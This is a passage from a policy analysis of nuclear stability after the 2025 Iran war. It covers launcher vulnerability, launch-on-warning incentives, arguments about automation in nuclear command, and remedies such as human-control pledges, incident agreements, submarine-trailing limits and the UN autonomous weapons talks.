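Most of the differences make a nuclear force harder to destroy than Iran's missile force. Israel and the United States could search for launchers for weeks, but a disarming strike on a nuclear force would have to succeed before the enemy decided to launch. Israeli and US aircraft could also fly over Iran fairly freely. According to FPRI (2025), a US foreign policy think tank, Iran's air defences could not protect launchers as they left their underground bases, so Israeli aircraft hit the vehicles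 and blocked the tunnels. China's much denser air defences could prevent this kind of hunt, according to an opinion piece in The Maritime Executive.

Scaring launch crews into hiding helped Israel because fewer missiles arrived each day. It would help much less against a nuclear force, whose crews could stay hidden and retaliate later.

A nuclear warhead can destroy a vehicle without landing right next to it, so a nuclear attacker could manage with less precise locations than Israel needed. Iran's experience is therefore a poor guide to how many launchers a US nuclear attack would destroy, but a better guide to how uncertain the attacker would be afterwards.

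### What a frightened state might do

The obvious responses to this threat would make the frightened state's retaliation more certain, but each creates a new risk for the United States.

| Response | How it helps the frightened state | Risk for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Build more missiles | some are more likely to survive | more warheads to aim at US silos |
| Disperse early | launchers are harder to find | dispersal looks like preparation to attack |
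| Launch on warning | silo missiles escape before the strike lands | a false alarm starts a war |
| Strike first | it uses its weapons before losing them | a nuclear attack on the US or its allies |

#### Building and dispersing

North Korea may do both. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) predicts that it will build more launchers and decoys, and perhaps many small bunkers instead of a few large ones. North Korea may also send its launchers into the field as soon as US forces start gathering in the region. The United States or South Korea could see this as an escalation and send more forces, which would seem to confirm North Korea's fears. 38 North bases these predictions on North Korea's situation, because the North Korean government had not commented publicly on the war's lessons.

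China's buildup fits the same pattern, but fear is not the only possible explanation. Zhang (*China's Nuclear Buildup*, 2026) writes that many people in Washington see the buildup as a sprint towards parity with the United States. Zhang uses Chinese sources to argue that the force's size and shape have depended since the 1960s on whom China's leaders consider their main adversary. CSIS mentions other possible motives, including great-power status and nuclear superiority.

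China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, so the 2025 attacks on Russian bombers and Iranian launchers cannot have started the buildup, though they may have persuaded Chinese leaders to continue it. China's choice of silos is puzzling if it wanted its missiles to survive an attack, unless it plans to launch them before US warheads land.

#### Launch on warning

China seems to be preparing to retaliate before incoming missiles land. The Pentagon thinks China has probably put missiles in more than 100 of its new silos to support an early warning counterstrike. China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three or four minutes, according to the Pentagon report that Erickson (2025) excerpts. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that these sensors and the chain of command are better evidence of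 China's changing doctrine than its warhead count.

The time left for leaders is:

**time to decide = missile's flight time − time to detect and report − time to launch**

Suppose reporting takes four minutes and launching takes five. Chinese leaders would have about 21 minutes to decide how to respond to an ICBM that takes 30 minutes to arrive, but only six if the missile came from a submarine close enough for it to arrive in 15.

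How risky this is depends on what else would survive. A leader who receives a warning does better to launch only if:

**chance the warning is real × harm from waiting > chance it is false × harm from launching by mistake**

A country that fears losing its ability to retaliate has reason to launch on weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose the harm from launching by mistake is 100, and the harm from waiting if the attack is real is only 10 for a country with secure submarines. Its leader should launch only if more than 91 percent sure that the attack is real. For a country that would lose nearly all its retaliation, the harm from waiting might be 80, which lowers the threshold to 56 percent. During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, Stanislav Petrov thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Under these assumptions, a leader of the second country who was that unsure could be led to launch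 by one more faulty sensor reading.

Launch on warning also protects poorly against drones, because missile-warning satellites are not designed to detect them. A government that feared drones would have to look for other evidence, such as lost radio contact with several launchers, which could have an innocent cause.

#### Striking first

Striking first is the least likely response but the most dangerous. According to 38 North, North Korea has more incentive to take any offensive action it wants before a US buildup is complete, because Washington seems to need weeks to assemble forces for a large attack. KEI's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* warns that the war may lead North Korea to lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons.

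Iran's experience could also encourage governments to wait, because many of its launchers survived. KEI itself thinks the war strengthens the case for North Korea's investment in bunkers and dispersed missiles. A government that trusted those measures would have less reason to strike first.

### Do confident states take fewer risks with automation?

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces. As with automatic launch, the state that expects to lose its leaders or missiles within minutes has the most to gain from taking the risk. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States. He treats this as an empirical question that the coming years will help answer.

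The few available cases give it limited support:

| State | Confidence in retaliation | Approach to automation | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | high | promised human control; keeps crews on nuclear bombers | yes |
| Soviet Union, 1980s | shaken | developed Perimeter | yes |
| North Korea | probably low | has hinted at automatic retaliation | yes, if it means it |
| Russia today | probably high | is developing Poseidon | not clearly |
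| China | probably moderate | promised human control | not clearly |

Russia does not fit the theory well, because its hundreds of warheads on submarines and mobile launchers should make it confident that it could retaliate. Horowitz points to Russia's conventional weakness, which might make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. But this explanation changes the theory, because a state could then take risks with automation even if it were confident in its retaliation.

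China gives up little by making its promise and might not mean it. If China keeps the promise, its example suggests that a state with real doubts about its forces may still want people in charge.

The type of government may explain the pattern just as well as confidence does. Horowitz himself suggests that autocratic leaders might turn to algorithms because they don't trust their own officers to obey. The only democracy in the table is also one of the most confident states, so these cases cannot separate the two explanations. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since having an automatic system may make a leader more confident.

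If Horowitz is right, other countries' automation could endanger the United States however confident it is in its own ability to retaliate. US drones that made North Korea doubt it could retaliate could push it towards an automatic launch system, and a false launch by that system could hit an American city.

### Can a fast conventional war force nuclear decisions?

Even a war with no nuclear attacks could change how a country plans to use its nuclear weapons. Horowitz describes a fear that AI will make conventional war so fast that a country could lose before its leaders had time to consider nuclear weapons. To avoid this, leaders might adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Time pressure also makes people rely more on intuition and less on careful judgment.

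Suppose drones hunting a country's conventional missiles also destroy some of its nuclear launchers because they cannot distinguish the two. If the country loses 2 percent of its remaining nuclear launchers a day, half are gone after about 34 days. At 10 percent a day, half are gone within a week. The faster rate leaves diplomats about four weeks less to arrange a ceasefire before leaders start to worry that they must use their remaining missiles or lose them.

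This argument has limits. Nuclear states already plan for conventional defeat, and Horowitz points out that even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. A country can lose its surface fleet in a day and still have all its missile submarines. AI could also detect an attack sooner, giving leaders more time to check whether it is real. The pressure is greatest when conventional attacks also damage nuclear forces or the command systems that nuclear and conventional forces share.

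Submarines ease this pressure on US leaders, but the United States has much less control over the pressure on an enemy's leaders. A very successful US campaign could frighten them the most.

### Which remedies would help?

Remedies can make forces harder to destroy or give leaders a more accurate view of how vulnerable their forces are. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) attributes the state of US–China nuclear relations more to widening gaps in perception than to deliberate strategy. If he is right, better information could help, but it would not reassure Chinese leaders who correctly believed that the United States could destroy most of their missiles.

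| Remedy | Protects forces? | Reduces fear? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement on human control | no | slightly | almost nothing |
| Political Declaration on military AI | no | slightly | published policies |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | no | yes, after an accident | notifications and some movements |
| Limits on trailing submarines | yes, if obeyed | yes, if believed | some violations |
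| UN rules on autonomous weapons | no | not yet | no rules exist |
| Local defences for nuclear forces | yes | yes, for their owner | much of the construction |

#### Promises of human control

Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control nuclear weapons addresses accidental launch, but it would not make China safer from a disarming strike ordered by American leaders. The statement does show that the two governments share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, and Horowitz suggests building on it with a wider agreement to keep a human in the loop for nuclear launches. He acknowledges that the states least sure they could retaliate have the most to gain from automatic launch and may be the least willing to sign.

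The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI more broadly. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz. It can reduce accidents by spreading habits such as careful testing and training. But it is not binding and does not limit how many drones a country can build or what they can follow.

#### An autonomous incidents agreement

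Horowitz also proposes an agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set up procedures to prevent naval encounters from escalating. Governments would share information about autonomous systems in the field and notify each other of accidents.

If a US underwater vehicle lost its way and surfaced near a Chinese missile submarine base, Chinese officers might think it was preparing an attack. Under an agreement, the United States could report the fault through a designated channel, perhaps before China found the vehicle.

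A notification might not convince them, because a government that had sent the vehicle on purpose would also call it an accident. It would be more believable if the United States had a record of reporting faults promptly, including embarrassing ones China hadn't noticed. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime and thinks the original reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. Sharing too much could also reveal what the systems can do or help a rival improve its own.

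#### Limits on trailing submarines

An agreement not to trail missile submarines would address the fear of losing them more directly. Horowitz explains that trailing an adversary's submarines may appeal to a navy but can create instability by making the adversary less confident that it could retaliate. He does not include a limit on trailing among his proposed measures, and such a limit would face two obvious difficulties.

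Mutual limits on tracking submarines would require the United States to give up more than China or Russia, because it is probably much better at following their submarines than they are at following its own. In return, its rivals might feel less need to launch quickly. US officials who want to be able to limit the damage from a nuclear war would probably reject that trade.

The other difficulty is verification. A pursuer tries to stay hidden, so a submarine crew that detects no pursuer may have missed one. If crews had a 10 percent chance of noticing each violation, they would have about a 65 percent chance of noticing at least one of ten violations. That might deter regular cheating but not a single attempt before a war. A crew that did notice a pursuer might keep quiet to avoid revealing how well its sonar worked.

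A narrower rule could keep uncrewed vehicles out of agreed areas around submarine bases. The locations of the bases are already public, so the rule would reveal little, and a captured vehicle would be physical evidence of a violation. The rule would not protect submarines farther out to sea.

#### The UN talks

The UN talks have produced no binding limits on autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so any one of those countries can block a decision.

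Most countries wanted more. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol lost its main provisions during the week. In the last hours, Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed from the text. Løvold writes for a newsletter run by a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also reports that the conference did not launch negotiations.

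Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might do little for nuclear stability. The talks are mainly about machines that kill without human control, and the draft rules dealt largely with humanitarian law. A treaty could still allow unarmed drones that follow launchers, software that finds launchers in satellite images, and remotely piloted drones like those over Iran. It would be more useful against weapons that might attack a nuclear radar or launcher without a person choosing that target.

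#### Protecting forces without threatening others

The United States could also protect its own forces without endangering anyone else's. CSIS suggests short-range interceptors that could defend ICBM silos but not cities, and shelters or other protection for bombers. These measures would strengthen both actual and perceived US second-strike capability, and they would not stop a Chinese retaliatory strike on American cities. A nationwide missile defence might stop such a strike, which is one reason China objects to Golden Dome.

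China could do the same with better tunnels, quieter submarines and more careful dispersal. If it trusted its hidden missiles, it would have less reason to launch its silo missiles on an uncertain warning, though many Americans would not welcome these improvements because they would make Chinese retaliation more certain. CSIS expects Beijing to be reluctant to discuss arms control until its forces are closer to US forces in both quality and number, so these improvements may have to come before an agreement rather than result from one.

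#### What inspectors could and could not check

Governments can verify objects much better than they can verify software. They can count silos, shelters and large interceptor sites by satellite, and inspectors under New START checked missiles and warheads in person. Mobile launchers are harder to count because governments can hide them, but the two sides could exchange lists and inspect a sample.

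Autonomy is far harder to verify. Horowitz notes that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. Inspectors could confirm that a drone had a radio link and that an operator approved each attack during a demonstration, but a software update the next day could let it attack without approval. Nuclear command systems present the same problem, and their owners would be even less willing to let a rival examine the code.
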